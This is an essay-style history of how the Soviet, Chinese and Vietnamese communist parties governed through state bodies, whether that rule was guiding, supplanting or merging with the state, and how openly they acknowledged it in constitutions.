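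China has used party groups more than the later Soviet Union did. A Chinese party group, or *dangzu*, has three to nine members and a secretary, and operates inside a non-party institution. China has more than 125,000 of them. Under the party's charter, they are to play a leading role and "discuss and decide" important questions in their institutions. A *dangzu* can run a ministry, whereas a Soviet party group told deputies how to vote. The minister is usually the group's secretary, but Wan Gang, the science minister from 2007 to 2018, belonged to one of the minor parties, so someone else led the group in his ministry. The Supreme People's Court also has a group, normally headed by the court's president.

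Overlapping membership goes furthest in the armed forces. The Chinese army belongs to the party and takes its orders from the party's Central Military Commission. The state also has a Central Military Commission, provided for in the constitution, and a Ministry of National Defence, but Sperber describes both as nameplates for the party's commission. They are useful abroad, for instance by giving foreign defence ministers a Chinese counterpart to meet.

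Ministries can obstruct one another even when party members run all of them. Burns explains that a Chinese minister has the same rank as a provincial governor, so neither can give the other orders. The party deals with this through leading small groups, which are committees of department heads under someone more senior. Tsai's (2026) *Integrated fragmentation and the role of leading small groups in Chinese politics* is the fullest recent account of how these groups work.

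A group has a leader, member departments, one lead department and an office. The lead department has priority in setting the agenda. The office researches the question and drafts the report that the leader reads out at the meeting. Afterwards the department heads go back to their ministries to carry out the group's decisions. If one of them is slow, the office telephones, visits or sends an investigation notice, and the office's director may report privately to the leader.

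In June 2014 state television broadcast a meeting of the group for finance and the economy, which gave outsiders a rare view of one. Xi Jinping, the general secretary, chaired it. The premier, the governor of the central bank and the heads of the planning commission and the ministries of finance, transport, water resources and several other fields attended. They would have to turn the group's conclusions into government regulations and budgets, and they were receiving those conclusions directly from the head of the party.

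The leader's influence over promotions gives the members a strong reason to comply. Most leaders rank at least one level above the department heads, and the party asks their opinion when one of those heads is up for promotion. Tsai describes an official whom the Organisation Department picked for promotion in 2009. A retired leader held up the promotion for a year by objecting that the man had ignored his orders in a leading small group and often missed its meetings. The story comes from one anonymous interview, so it cannot show how often this happens.

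Some of these groups belong to the government. A vice-premier first led the food safety commission, for example, and the premier later took it over to give it more weight. Under Xi, however, the most powerful groups are party bodies that he chairs himself, several of them now called commissions. Tsai argues that they have taken over much of the Politburo's work. Xi has six colleagues on the Politburo's Standing Committee, but only two or three of them sit on a given commission, as his deputies. Besides directing the state, these bodies have thus helped the general secretary bypass the rest of the party leadership.

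Part of the evidence for this is rather weak. Tsai points out that the commission on reform reviewed fifteen documents at its first meeting in March 2018, while the Politburo reviewed one at its meeting the following month. Two meetings do not prove much, and one document on the national budget could matter more than fifteen on procedure. The membership of the commissions is better evidence, because it shows who is present when the party settles a policy.

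### How complete was the party's control?

Even with all these devices, the party's own personnel officials believed there were limits to what the party could make the state do.

Lewin found the minutes of a closed meeting that the staff of the Cadres Directorate held with Kuznetsov in June 1946. One speaker said that the staff had lost power. Another asked when anyone had last seen a minister come to their office. On the central list, 5,697 people, or 14 per cent of those in posts, were working without confirmation, in some cases for about a year. Kuznetsov reported in late 1947 that certain ministries had made between 70 and 90 per cent of their appointments to listed posts without asking the Central Committee. They asked for approval after the new people had started work. According to Kuznetsov, ministers preferred to settle appointments with the Council of Ministers, along with their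 supplies of metal, cement and timber.

Some party officials had also come to depend on the managers they were supposed to supervise. During and after the war, economic ministries gave local party secretaries bonuses, built them country houses and found them places in good sanatoriums. Kuznetsov called this a form of bribery and said party organisations had to regain their independence. Within the Directorate, the sections that oversaw particular industries tended to become "an appendage" of those industries' ministries, and the Directorate's chiefs usually backed the minister's candidate over the one their sections preferred.

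Much of what the party's staff did was approve other people's choices, and their workload made this hard to avoid. After its reorganisation the Directorate had about 650 officials for some 42,000 posts, or roughly 64 posts each. In the second half of 1947 it recorded 2,940 appointments and 2,166 dismissals, or about 28 decisions a day, weekends included. A minister who had worked with a candidate for ten years also knew far more about him than an official with a file. The party's staff were in the position of the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. Lewin concludes that the system was "an enormous bargaining field", in which ministers lobbied for their candidates and sometimes over which jobs should be on the lists.

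The figures come from a time of disruption caused by the war, and Kuznetsov, who was promoting a reform, had a reason to make the disorder sound serious. But he and his staff were speaking in private and admitting their own failures, which makes the figures more believable. There is also evidence of loose control in later years. Pivovarov identifies the period from March 1953 to the middle of 1954 as another in which ministries filled posts without clearing the appointments first. Fedorov (2021) found that provincial party committees cut their lists to between a third and two-fifths of their former size in 1956–57. For the first time, posts that the committees only registered outnumbered those they approved.

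These cuts do not necessarily mean that the party was losing control. Fedorov attributes an earlier reduction, of 40 to 45 per cent, to the volume of work and to staff cuts. When the leaders wanted more control over farming in 1954–55, they had the provincial lists expanded again, mainly to include the chairmen of collective farms. A shorter list may also be more effective, because officials with fewer candidates to check can look at each one properly.

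In *Limitations of Party Control*, Lane and Ross used the biographies of 212 Soviet officials of ministerial rank to sort them into four groups by how much experience they had of party work. People with a party background were well represented in the bodies that dealt with ideology, coercion and culture, but the industrial and defence-industry ministries had mostly promoted people who had risen within the state bureaucracy. Lane and Ross concluded that the government had considerable autonomy, that party leaders tried and failed to control it, and that this helped bring the system down.

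That is good evidence that the party seldom put its own full-time officials in charge of industry, but weaker evidence that it did not control the people who ran it. An engineer who rose through the steel ministry had almost certainly joined the party and would have needed its approval at several points on the way up. A career record shows where the engineer worked, but not which rivals the party had blocked or what the engineer avoided doing for fear of being blocked too.

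Other observers thought the party's control was very strong until the end. The CIA's *Gorbachev's Reorganization of the Party* (1989) called the apparatus's hold a "stranglehold" that the general secretary was trying to break. Hahn (2015), in *Perestroika's Demise*, argues that the apparatus bound together the army, the police, the economic ministries and the provinces, and that removing it destroyed the unity of the state. If the ministries had been independent of the party, removing the apparatus should have made less difference.

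Hahn's argument is easier to reconcile with Lewin's than it first appears. The party could nearly always get a specific act from the state when its leaders cared about it, as they did with Crimea, and it could dismiss any official who defied it. It was much worse at supervising the daily work of ministries whose officials understood that work better than the party did. But no ministry had authority over the others, so when two of them wanted the same steel or railway wagons, someone above both had to decide, usually the party.

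## Guiding, supplanting and merging

A party official who settles a dispute over railway wagons can easily end up running the railway. Communist leaders worried about this from the beginning, and for a century they have told party officials to lead the state without doing its work.

Suppose a province needs more schools. When the party guides, its provincial committee decides to put schools before roads and picks the head of the education department, who draws up the plan, signs the contracts and answers for the result. When the party supplants the department, a party secretary calls the builders and allocates the bricks, while the department keeps its name and staff but does little except sign. Russian communists criticized this as *podmena*. When party and state merge, a single office does the work of both, perhaps under two names, or one person heads both the party and state bodies.

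### The rule of 1919

The party's Eighth Congress set the rule in March 1919, during the civil war: "The party strives to direct the work of the soviets, not to replace them" (in English in Gregor 1974, *Resolutions and decisions of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union*). The party was to act through the soviets and within the Soviet constitution. The delegates warned that confusing the functions of party and state would be fatal, especially in military matters, and told party organisations never to exercise "petty tutelage" over the soviets.

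None of this made the soviets independent. In the same resolution, the delegates called on the party to win undivided political supremacy in the soviets and actual control over all their work. Every soviet organisation was to have a party fraction under strict discipline. Guiding and supplanting therefore differ in who does the work, but the party has the final say in both. By this standard, the 1954 transfer of Crimea was a clear example of guidance, since party leaders made the decision and state bodies did the paperwork.

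The delegates also complained that the party's best people were pouring into soviet posts and giving them all their time, while careerists were joining the party because it was in power. Taking on the soviet's work would have stretched a party committee even further.

The soviets gained little from the rule. At a party conference that December, Timofei Sapronov criticized the weakness of the local soviets' executive committees, and the delegates passed his resolution instead of the official one. The national Congress of Soviets opened the next day and accepted most of his proposals, but according to Gregor the authorities never put them into effect.

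### Why leaders repeated the rule and broke it

Party secretaries answered to Moscow for the harvest and for the output of local factories. A secretary who only gave guidance could lose the job over a manager's failure, so when spare parts ran out it made sense to ring the supplier. State officials encouraged this by taking their problems to the party, as Kamenev had done with the canned meat. Each intervention could be reasonable, but enough of them turned the party committee into a second economic office, which usually knew less than the state office whose work it was doing.

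This was bad for the party too. A party secretary who had shared out the bricks himself was in no position to check whether it had been done fairly. The party also could not easily blame a department for a plan that party officials had run. And officials who spent their days on spare parts had less time for appointing people to posts, which was the party apparatus's main source of power.

Holding back was also risky, as the ministries' unapproved appointments in Kuznetsov's time had shown. Soviet leaders had reason to fear both the party losing control and the party turning into an administration. They could not use the rule of 1919 to decide where to stop, because nobody had worked out how closely the party could supervise a coal ministry without running it.

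### China before 1987

Chinese leaders have tried all three relations, sometimes within a few years of each other. Liu's *Zhongyang zhengfu ji qi gongzuo bumen dangzu zhidu bianqian yanjiu* (2020) describes the three tiers of party groups that the party set up in the central government after it took power in 1949. The tiers slowed the government down. In 1953 the leaders abolished the top one, the group for the whole cabinet, so that the Central Committee could deal directly with the groups below.

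In 1958 they went further and created five small groups, for economics, law, foreign affairs, science, and culture and education, which answered to the Politburo and the Secretariat. The Central Committee's notice said there was only one "political design institute". The Politburo would set broad policy, the Secretariat would make the specific arrangements, and government bodies could offer suggestions, settle details and carry out the work. The notice summed this up as *dangzheng bufen*, "no separation of party and government". In 1980 Deng Xiaoping used the same phrase for a fault that needed correcting.

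The Cultural Revolution came between those dates. Mao Zedong launched this mass campaign in 1966 against much of his own bureaucracy. According to the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Research Group on 'China' FY2021-#3* (2022), party and government organisations stopped functioning and the army ruled for a time. The party charter of 1969 did not mention party groups. The party revived them after Mao died.

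Deng made the case for separation at an enlarged Politburo meeting in August 1980, in his speech *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership* (1980). He began by saying that Hua Guofeng, the party chairman, would hand the premiership to Zhao Ziyang, and that Deng himself and four other senior leaders would stop serving as vice-premiers. He argued that leaders without government jobs could concentrate on the party and its policies, while the government built its own strong chain of command. He presented this as a way of improving the party's leadership, much as the delegates of 1919 had done. New party and state constitutions followed in 1982. Country Studies' *Party and Government* explains that they abolished the post of party chairman and restored the state presidency, which gave the government more weight.

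### The plan of 1987

Zhao Ziyang was general secretary by the time the party tried to put Deng's idea fully into practice. In October 1987 he told the Thirteenth Party Congress that the party groups in government departments should gradually be abolished. Each group answered to the party committee that had approved it, and Zhao said this harmed the unity and efficiency of the government's work.

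Liu reports two other arguments from the discussions before the congress. One was that a party group exists to hold communists together inside an organisation where they face opponents, and the government contained none. The other was that party groups decide collectively, whereas the 1982 state constitution made each minister personally responsible for the ministry. A minister outvoted by the group would have had to answer for somebody else's decision. The congress deleted the clause on party groups in government from the charter, and many departments abolished their groups.

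Zhao had already pressed for faster progress in an internal speech on 14 October. According to the German report *Trennung Partei- und Regierungsfunktionen*, the party's *People's Daily* did not print extracts on its front page until 26 November. The newspaper also carried an essay in which Yan, who had apparently helped draft Zhao's congress report, explained to the public why the party should withdraw from direct administration.

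In September 1987, before the congress met, the CIA's *China* (1987) described cadres who were unhappy that reform had lowered the party's profile and reduced its powers. The CIA thought they might well be a majority at the party's middle levels.

The plan ended when Zhao fell from power in 1989 over the Tiananmen Square protests and the reformists around him lost their influence. That June, the Central Committee insisted that the party must lead the government through its organisation and ideas as well as its policies. Party groups returned to the ministries, and the 1992 charter provided for them again.

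The Japan Institute of International Affairs notes that Chinese leaders judged that the abolition had weakened the party, and that current research in China agrees. That verdict deserves some caution. The experiment lasted about twenty months and was still incomplete when a political crisis in the capital ended it. Nobody seems to have shown that ministries without party groups performed worse or obeyed less, and researchers in China publish under the party that reversed the policy. Still, the leaders had just feared losing power altogether, so it is easy to see why they did not want to wait for better evidence.

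Party groups have disappeared from the ministries twice, for opposite reasons. In the late 1960s there was hardly a functioning government for them to direct, and in 1987 Zhao wanted ministers to manage without them. Party groups are useful mainly to a party that wants to keep the government separate but still control it.

Jiang Zemin, who succeeded Zhao as general secretary, kept the old rule even as the groups came back. He said the party was not the organ of state power and could not take over the functions of state bodies.

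### The party commissions

Xi Jinping, who became general secretary in 2012, dropped the language of separating party and government. Wang Qishan, then the party's anti-corruption chief, said in March 2017 that under the party's leadership there was a division of work between party and government but no separation. The party issued trial rules for its party groups in 2015 and made them permanent in 2019. The Japan Institute of International Affairs considers that most of this put existing practice into writing.

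The 2018 reorganisation changed more, affecting 1.8 million posts in 31 organisations, according to official media. *The Party leads on everything*, a paper from the Berlin-based China institute MERICS, counts eight party commissions in charge of crucial decisions across all major policy fields. Whenever a party body and a state body merged, the party side took over. For example, the party absorbed the offices that managed the civil service and put the state's academy for officials under the Central Party School.

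A second round in 2023 created more party bodies, including commissions for finance and for science and technology. In March 2024 the State Council law was revised for the first time since it was passed in 1982. It now requires the State Council, China's cabinet, to implement the party leadership's decisions. The South China Morning Post's *'Two sessions' 2024* (2024) quotes Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of the Central Party School's newspaper, as saying that Xi had made the cabinet "just an arm to execute the party's policy decisions". The cabinet had also removed several provisions on openness from its working rules, and it now met two or three times a month instead of weekly.

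On 30 June 2025 the Politburo reviewed rules for the party's "decision-making, deliberative and coordinating institutions", meaning the commissions and similar bodies. According to Xinhua's official account, *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), these bodies should plan, discuss and oversee major tasks but "avoid taking over others' functions or overstepping boundaries". The leadership had spent seven years moving power into the commissions and was now warning them not to supplant other bodies.

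Some outside analysts took the warning as a clue to Xi's position. In *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations*, Hope, Johnson and colleagues set out two readings. Xi may have been tightening a system he controlled, or his colleagues may have been binding him to procedures. He headed five of the ten bodies on an unofficial list, so a warning about overstepping could have been aimed at him.

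The phrase is weak evidence for either view. The Eighth Congress adopted much the same warning in 1919, when Lenin was in no danger from his colleagues, and Jiang repeated it while he was strengthening the party's hold on the ministries. An ordinary administrative concern would also explain it, since Chinese scholars cited by MERICS had pointed out that top-level commissions can become bottlenecks and slow decisions below. The official account also did not specify whose functions the commissions should leave alone, so "others" could include other party offices as well as ministries.

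### Has the party absorbed the Chinese state?

MERICS described the 2018 reforms as the full integration of state and party, and concluded that discussion of separating them was over. The Diplomat's *What Is the State of the Chinese State?* disputes the idea that the state has disappeared. It points out that in the 2023 round only one state agency moved directly under the party, while others gained rank and two new ones were created.

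The changes to particular bodies were quite varied:

| Year | Body | What happened | Closest relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | National Supervisory Commission | New state body, joined to the party's discipline commission and led by it | Merging |
| 2018 | Cyberspace Administration | Went directly under the Central Committee | Merging |
| 2023 | Hong Kong and Macao Affairs Office | Became a Central Committee office but kept its state nameplate | Merging |
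| 2023 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Remained a ministry and also became the office of a party commission | Between guiding and merging |
| 2023 | National Administration of Financial Regulation | New state regulator, with a party commission overseeing its field | Guiding |
| 2023 | National Data Bureau | New state body under the planning commission | Guiding |

The Diplomat also argues that the state still has real capacity. Ministries and the legislature publish draft laws for comment, China regulated algorithms and artificial intelligence earlier than most countries, and local governments try out schemes such as carbon trading. Administrative law lets citizens request information and sue state bodies, though this works imperfectly. Officials still have to deliver growth and stability, and they compete over how to do so.

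This is good evidence that the state does a great deal of skilled work, but not that it decides much against the party's wishes. The number of agencies transferred to the party is a poor measure of the state's independence. The science ministry, for instance, is still listed as a cabinet department, although the whole ministry now serves a party commission.

The article's legal point about the party charter is also weaker than it looks. Under the charter, party organisations inside state agencies should assist the agencies' work and not direct it, but that clause covers the ordinary party branches to which employees belong. A ministry's party group is a different body, and the Japan Institute of International Affairs lists law-making, personnel, budgets and reform proposals among the matters party groups discuss.

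The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. MERICS also thinks that Xi wants a professional and effective administration that serves the party's agenda, and that he does not take Mao's near-destruction of the state as a model. Both accounts therefore describe a working state under closer party direction. They disagree mainly about how much discretion the state retains, which is hard to judge from organisation charts. A better test would be to follow decisions on which a ministry and a party commission disagreed, but the commissions rarely let outsiders see enough to do so.

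### One person at the top of both ladders

A merger of posts is easier to see than a merger of offices, but it may change much less. Brezhnev became head of state in 1977, usually explained as a need for a state title in diplomacy. That explanation has some merit, since the title gave him the same formal rank as the presidents he met.

But Brezhnev's signature as general secretary had been accepted at Helsinki two years earlier, so he could evidently manage without the title. Status and rivalry probably mattered at least as much. The change removed Podgorny and gave an ageing leader the highest honour the state could offer. It added little to his work, because Vasily Kuznetsov became his first deputy in October 1977 and took on many of the routine duties. Brezhnev's first two successors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, each became head of state within months of taking over the party.

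In China different people held the top posts for most of the 1980s. In early 1989 Zhao led the party, Yang Shangkun was president, Li Peng was premier and Deng chaired the military commissions. These leaders split over how to handle the Tiananmen protests. Afterwards the party concentrated three of the posts in Jiang, who became general secretary and military chairman in 1989 and president in 1993. Hu Jintao and Xi later held the same three posts, though neither took all three at once.

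Jiang defended the combination as the most suitable arrangement for such a large party and country. It makes an open split at the top less likely, and it gives the party leader a title that foreign governments recognise. The Chinese presidency has few powers, so it adds little to the leader's authority at home. Other leaders have continued to hold the premiership, which comes with a large administration.

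Vietnam kept the posts of party leader and head of state apart for longer. In late 2024 Radio Free Asia's *Việt Nam* (2024) described it as the only communist country that did so. Two leaders had each held both posts for short periods, after vacancies in 2018 and 2024. The second, General Secretary To Lam, handed the presidency to Luong Cuong in October 2024. Dividing the top offices let several leaders share power and made it harder for any one of them to dominate.

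The habit ended on 7 April 2026, when the National Assembly elected To Lam, the party's nominee, president for five years. All 495 deputies present voted for him, and five were absent (Fatimah 2026, *Vietnam elects Communist Party leader To Lam as president*). According to Nguyen (2026, *Can Vietnam's powerful new leadership deliver its development goals?*), he was the first general secretary to also be president from the start of a term since Vietnam's reforms began four decades earlier.

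To Lam was powerful before he took the title. In less than two years as party leader, he had pushed aside his competitors, abolished ministries and merged provinces, cutting their number from 63 to 34. The unanimous vote mostly confirmed that power, but it also removed a second senior figure who might have become a focus for opposition. That may matter more in a crisis than in an ordinary year.

According to the Vietnamese Embassy in Madrid, To Lam held a ceremony at the Presidential Palace the day after the vote. He gave the new prime minister, Le Minh Hung, the Politburo's decisions setting up the Government Party Committee with Hung as its secretary. These decisions placed Hung under the Politburo. To Lam then gave the deputy prime ministers and ministers their state appointments, which the National Assembly had approved that day and which gave them legal authority to sign official documents.

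So party and state stayed separate even after To Lam took the top post in each. He still needed the assembly to vote and the ministries to issue orders, and the party kept its own committee inside the government. He held both posts in late November 2026, when he gave the previous president and prime minister their retirement papers, as VietNamNet's *Top leader presents retirement decisions to senior officials* (2026) reported. A deeper merger would have to include the staff below him, for example by combining party departments with ministries. Some of China's changes in 2018 did this, but they left most ministries in place.

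### One body or two?

Scholars usually call a system like this a party-state, though one objection to the term is that it blurs two bodies that need separate study. Chinese law gives people some means of questioning or suing a state agency, while Hope and colleagues note that the party's commissions work outside constitutional constraints and external oversight. A complaint about data rules therefore has a better chance if a state bureau made the rules. A researcher who treats party and state as a single actor will also miss the kind of bargaining that Lewin found in the Soviet files.

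Wen-Hsuan Tsai acknowledges in *The role of China's political institutions in the Xi Jinping era* (2026) that the party and the state are sometimes not clearly distinguished. Tsai also cites Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard's suggestion that China may have changed from a "party-state" into a "state-party", in which the party takes the lead in all political affairs. The new term puts the emphasis on the party, but it still implies that the party and the state were separate to begin with.

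The opposite objection is that the party and the state were never separate organisations. Doyon and Froissart write that the Chinese party became "a political regime in its own right" in 1949. On this view, the ministries have always been working parts of the party's rule, and their separate names only hide that. Krasin, the commissar in the canned meat affair, made a similar point at the Soviet party congress of 1923, when he told the leaders that they were no longer an underground party but the government of a vast country. Wang's 2017 remark about a division of work also fits, because one would expect such a division within a single organisation.

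The long history of warnings against supplanting counts against the simplest version of this view, because leaders would hardly keep telling party officials to leave the state's work alone if the state had no distinct work, staff or expertise. But a company's head office may give its managers the same advice about the branches, and that doesn't make the branches independent. The warnings show that the state could do things the party could not do well, but not that it could have refused the party.

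Which description is better depends on what one wants to explain. Treating party and state as one body is more accurate for explaining who could overrule whom, since the party could dismiss any minister but ministers could not dismiss the Politburo. It helps to treat them as separate when asking who had the knowledge, who signed and whom a citizen could sue. The two views also lead to different expectations about what happens when a ruling party gives up power. If the state is only a part of the party, it should collapse without it, whereas a state that can function independently should be able to serve new rulers.

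## Admitted in public, secret in its workings

It was public knowledge in Moscow and Beijing that the Communist party was in charge. Its leaders said so in speeches and eventually wrote it into the constitution, but they revealed far less about how they governed.

### Three things a ruler can hide

A person or body that rules through other people's offices can hide three things. The most basic is the fact of rule, that it is in charge at all. The second is the method, which includes who makes the decisions, in which committees, and how orders reach the people who sign them. The third is the aim the ruler is pursuing.

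A ruler can hide one of these without hiding the others. A king's favourite may have to hide that he rules, because the other courtiers would object if they knew. An occupying army cannot hide that it rules, but its commanders may keep quiet about what they want from the country.

Rule is covert when the people subject to it do not know it exists. It is acknowledged when a body outside the formal offices publicly admits it governs, however secret it keeps its workings. The distinction applies to any power behind an office, whether a party, a courtier or an AI system.

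### From a pamphlet to the constitution

Lenin made the plainest early admission in *"Left-Wing" Communism*, a 1920 pamphlet written to correct communists abroad. Some German communists refused to work in the existing trade unions and contrasted the dictatorship of leaders with the dictatorship of the masses. Lenin answered by explaining how Russia was run. The party had 611,000 members. Its congress elected a Central Committee of nineteen, which elected two bureaus of five to do the daily work in Moscow. Lenin said this looked like a full-fledged "oligarchy", and added that no state institution decided any important political or organisational question without the Central Committee's guidance.

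Lenin also revealed some of the method. The trade unions had over four million members and were formally independent of the party, but communists ran nearly all their governing bodies and carried out the party's directives. Lenin considered this arrangement a strength because it connected a small party with workers who would never join it. He thought it would be very foolish to require workers to endorse the dictatorship before joining a union.

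Stalin (1926), in *Concerning Questions of Leninism*, repeated Lenin's statement almost word for word. The soviets and other mass organisations, he wrote, did not decide a single important question without guiding directives from the party. But he denied that this amounted to a dictatorship of the party. According to official doctrine, the working class exercised a dictatorship, and at least one party writer had concluded that the party's dictatorship was the same thing. Stalin gave five reasons why it was not:

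- Lenin had said that the dictatorship of the working class was "in essence" that of its organised minority, and "in essence" does not mean "wholly".
- A directive achieves nothing until organisations carry it out and the population complies, so the party has to consider what people are willing and able to do.
- The whole class wages the class struggle. The party directs it but cannot replace it.
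- The party governs through the soviets. It is the core of state power, but it is not the same thing as the state and should not supplant it.
- Dictatorship means force, and the party leads its own class by persuasion.

The argument about "in essence" is mostly wordplay. The one about compliance is better, since the ministries' habit of making appointments without asking shows that orders were not carried out automatically. The claim about persuasion was untrue when Stalin made it. In early 1921 the authorities had imposed martial law on Petrograd during a wave of strikes and sent troops against rebellious sailors at Kronstadt. None of the five reasons contradicts the fact that the party ruled. Stalin was objecting to a name for its rule, and he wrote in the same passage that the party "governs the country".

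The admission reached the constitution ten years later. That April, Trotsky (1936) complained from exile in *The New Constitution of the USSR* that officials were drafting the text behind the Kremlin walls and that nobody outside had seen it. The government then published a draft and invited amendments. Stalin (1936) presented it to a congress of soviets in November, and said that a party programme deals with the future, whereas a constitution registers what a country has already achieved. Foreign critics had complained that the draft left the party's leading position untouched. Stalin agreed that it did, and said the Bolsheviks regarded this as a merit. He argued that different parties represented classes with hostile interests, and that the Soviet Union had room for only one party because it no longer had such classes.

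The resulting clause is easy to miss because it comes near the end of Article 126 of the *1936 Constitution of the USSR*, in the chapter on citizens' rights and duties. The article is mainly about the right to join trade unions, sports clubs and scientific societies. The clause says that the most politically conscious citizens unite in the Communist Party, the "leading core" of all working people's organisations, "both public and state". The word "state" extended the party's leading role to the whole government. The chapters on state organs, where a reader would look to find out who ruled, name the Supreme Soviet.

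The 1977 Soviet constitution moved the party to Article 6, in the opening chapter on the political system. It called the party the "leading and guiding force" of Soviet society and the nucleus of all state organisations, and gave it the task of determining the course of home and foreign policy. It also required party organisations to work within the constitution.

Brezhnev (1977), in *On the Draft Constitution (Fundamental Law)*, reported that more than 140 million people had taken part in the public discussion and sent in some 400,000 proposals. Some citizens proposed that party bodies take over state functions directly and that the Politburo have the power to legislate, which would have brought formal authority into line with real authority. Brezhnev, who chaired the constitution commission, called the idea "profoundly erroneous", saying that it confused people about the party's role and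 obscured the importance of the soviets. He cited the rule of 1919 in support.

Soviet leaders were willing to have the law record that the party led, but not that a committee of about twenty people made the main decisions. The words "leading" and "guiding" were true, but too mild and vague to show that the party could dismiss any minister in the country.

### China's version, and the years in between

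China's National People's Congress added a similar sentence to the first article of the country's constitution on 11 March 2018. The sentence calls the leadership of the Communist Party the "defining feature" of socialism with Chinese characteristics. According to NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018), 2,958 delegates voted for the amendments, two against, and three abstained. The wording came from a speech Xi had given in 2014.

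The party decided on the amendments out of public view, much as it decided on other things, even though they included a sentence admitting its leadership. Lin (2019), in *The 2018 Constitutional Amendments*, traces the process back to a decision by the top leaders on 29 September 2017. They consulted only within the party, at a fairly high level, until mid-December. The public first saw the draft in late January, nearly four months after the leaders' decision and about six weeks before the vote.

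The constitutions of 1975 and 1978 each named the party in an article. The drafters of the 1982 constitution, which is still in force, left the party's name out of the main body, and it returned in 2018. NPC Observer describes 2018 as the first time the name entered the main body, which is true only of the 1982 constitution. The following intervals are counted from the year each party took power.

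| Constitution | Where the party appears | Approximate years after taking power |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1924 | Nowhere | 6 |
| Soviet Union, 1936 | Article 126, on associations | 19 |
| Soviet Union, 1977 | Article 6, on the political system | 60 |
| China, 1954 | Preamble only | 5 |
| China, 1975 | Article 2 | 25 |
| China, 1982 | Preamble only | 33 |
| China, amendment of 2018 | Article 1, as well as the preamble | 68 |

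Normalisation is the process by which people come to expect and justify rule from outside the formal offices, and finally write it into the rules. In the Soviet Union, sixteen years passed between Lenin's pamphlet and Article 126, and another forty-one before Article 6. The Chinese dates show that the process can reverse.

### Did the law create the power or record it?

The constitution mostly recorded power the party already had. The Soviet party chose ministers and settled policy throughout the twelve years when the constitution did not mention it. Stalin's account of what a constitution is for supports this, though he also had a political reason to present the document as a list of achievements. An encyclopedia article on the *Constitution of 1977* calls that text a mixture of fact and fiction, and counts the statement about the party's leading role among the facts.

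Lin reaches the same conclusion about China. The party had led the country since 1949, and its secretary was already the most powerful official at every level of government, so stating its leadership in Article 1 would make no practical difference. In 1982 the drafters of China's constitution removed the party's own article, and the party ruled without one for the next thirty-six years. This suggests that its power didn't depend on the article. The evidence is imperfect, though, because the preamble still mentioned the party's leadership, and most Chinese constitutional scholars give the preamble the same legal force as the articles.

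Codification did, however, let an official who wanted to ban a new party cite the constitution instead of just the leaders' wishes. Deseret News' *Article 6 is key to communist rule* reports that people interpreted the Soviet article as ruling out competing parties. NPC Observer similarly says that if the preamble to China's constitution has no legal force, the sentence added in 2018 made a competitive multi-party system unconstitutional for the first time. The practical gain for the party was small, since neither country had tolerated serious rivals before.

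Article 6 had a drawback for the party, because its opponents could cite the text too. Many Soviet citizens demanded its repeal before it was changed in 1990, and it would have been harder to campaign against a practice that no law mentioned.

Other amendments passed in China on the same day went beyond recording existing practice. They created the supervisory commissions, a new branch of the state that works jointly with the party's discipline inspectors. Lin thinks this will matter more in the long run than the sentence about leadership. The inspectors had long worked as one unit with the old supervision ministry and could already investigate officials, but the amendments gave them a state body with its own legal footing, which courts and prosecutors had to deal with.

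### What stayed secret

Article 6 stated that the party set the course of foreign policy, but the public could not find out what the Politburo had discussed that week, who had argued against whom, or which posts were on the Central Committee's appointment lists. From late 1982 Soviet newspapers printed short notices of Politburo meetings, but these gave the agreed results without the arguments. The minutes and the lists stayed in closed archives until shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved.

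The party was also less candid about its particular aims than its general ones. It published its programme, its economic plans and its intention to build communism, but kept secret the protocol of August 1939 in which the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany divided much of eastern Europe between them. The Soviet authorities denied for fifty years that the protocol existed.

China's Communist Party has been discreet even about its offices. The journalist Richard McGregor described this in *The Party* (2010), and Žižek quotes the main passage in his review of the book, *Can you give my son a job?* McGregor found that the departments in charge of personnel and the media deliberately kept a low profile. The state media rarely named the members of the leading small groups, and did not mention many of the groups at all. The Organisation Department had no sign outside its Beijing headquarters and no listed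 telephone number. Senior officials used a separate telephone network with unlisted numbers, known as the "red machine".

The party has become somewhat more open since then, as the televised meeting of 2014 showed, and official media now name the main party commissions and report some of their meetings. But serious research on them remains difficult. *Reshaping the State* (Tsai 2026), which contains the study of leading small groups, says that how they operate is largely unknown to scholars outside China and that there is too little material for case studies of individual groups. Tsai and several co-authors interviewed 105 people between 2015 and 2023, many of them classmates, relatives or students. They could not arrange interviews at the higher levels, so they inferred how the centre works partly from counties and cities, which have similar offices. This method is reasonable for learning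 what a department does, but it can't show what was said at a meeting Xi chaired.

The party admitted that it ruled but kept its workings secret, probably in part to preserve unity. If the Politburo had published its votes, ministers and provincial secretaries would have known which leaders to approach with a complaint, and the losing side would have known where to look for support. The events of June 1957 show how much could depend on who learned of a split at the top, and how quickly. Secrecy also made it harder to blame anyone in particular when a policy went wrong.

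### Three harder cases

Not every communist party admitted its power from the start, and not every ruler in a communist state was a party.

**East Germany.** At the end of April 1945 a group of German communists under Walter Ulbricht flew from Moscow to the outskirts of Berlin, where they helped the Soviet army set up local administrations. Wolfgang Leonhard, the youngest of them, later recalled Ulbricht's instructions. Mayors in working-class districts should generally be Social Democrats, and those in middle-class districts should be respectable non-communists. Communists should become deputy mayors and heads of personnel, and should control the police. Ulbricht said that the arrangement had to look democratic but that the communists must control everything.

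Leonhard published this account ten years later, after breaking with the party, so he may have sharpened the wording, but the appointments fit it well. Berlin's first post-war mayor was Arthur Werner, an engineer who belonged to no party, and his deputy was the communist Karl Maron. In June 1945 the German Communist Party declared that it would be wrong to impose the Soviet system on Germany and called for a parliamentary republic. Historians still disagree about whether the declaration was a lie. Stalin may not yet have decided what to do with Germany.

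In April 1946 the communists absorbed the Social Democrats of the Soviet zone into a new Socialist Unity Party. Within a few years it openly claimed the leading role, and in 1968 East Germany put that role in the first article of its constitution. The disguise therefore lasted only while the party was taking control, and it was fairly thin even then, since everybody could see that the Soviet army was occupying the country.

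**Cambodia.** Communist forces captured Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975 and emptied the city within days, telling many people that they could return soon or that American bombers were coming. The new rulers gave orders in the name of Angkar, "the Organisation", without revealing that it was a communist party. Their constitution of January 1976 did not mention the party. When a man called Pol Pot became prime minister that April, few people realised that he was Saloth Sar, a former schoolteacher who had led the party for over a decade. He announced the party's existence in a speech in late September 1977, shortly before he visited China.

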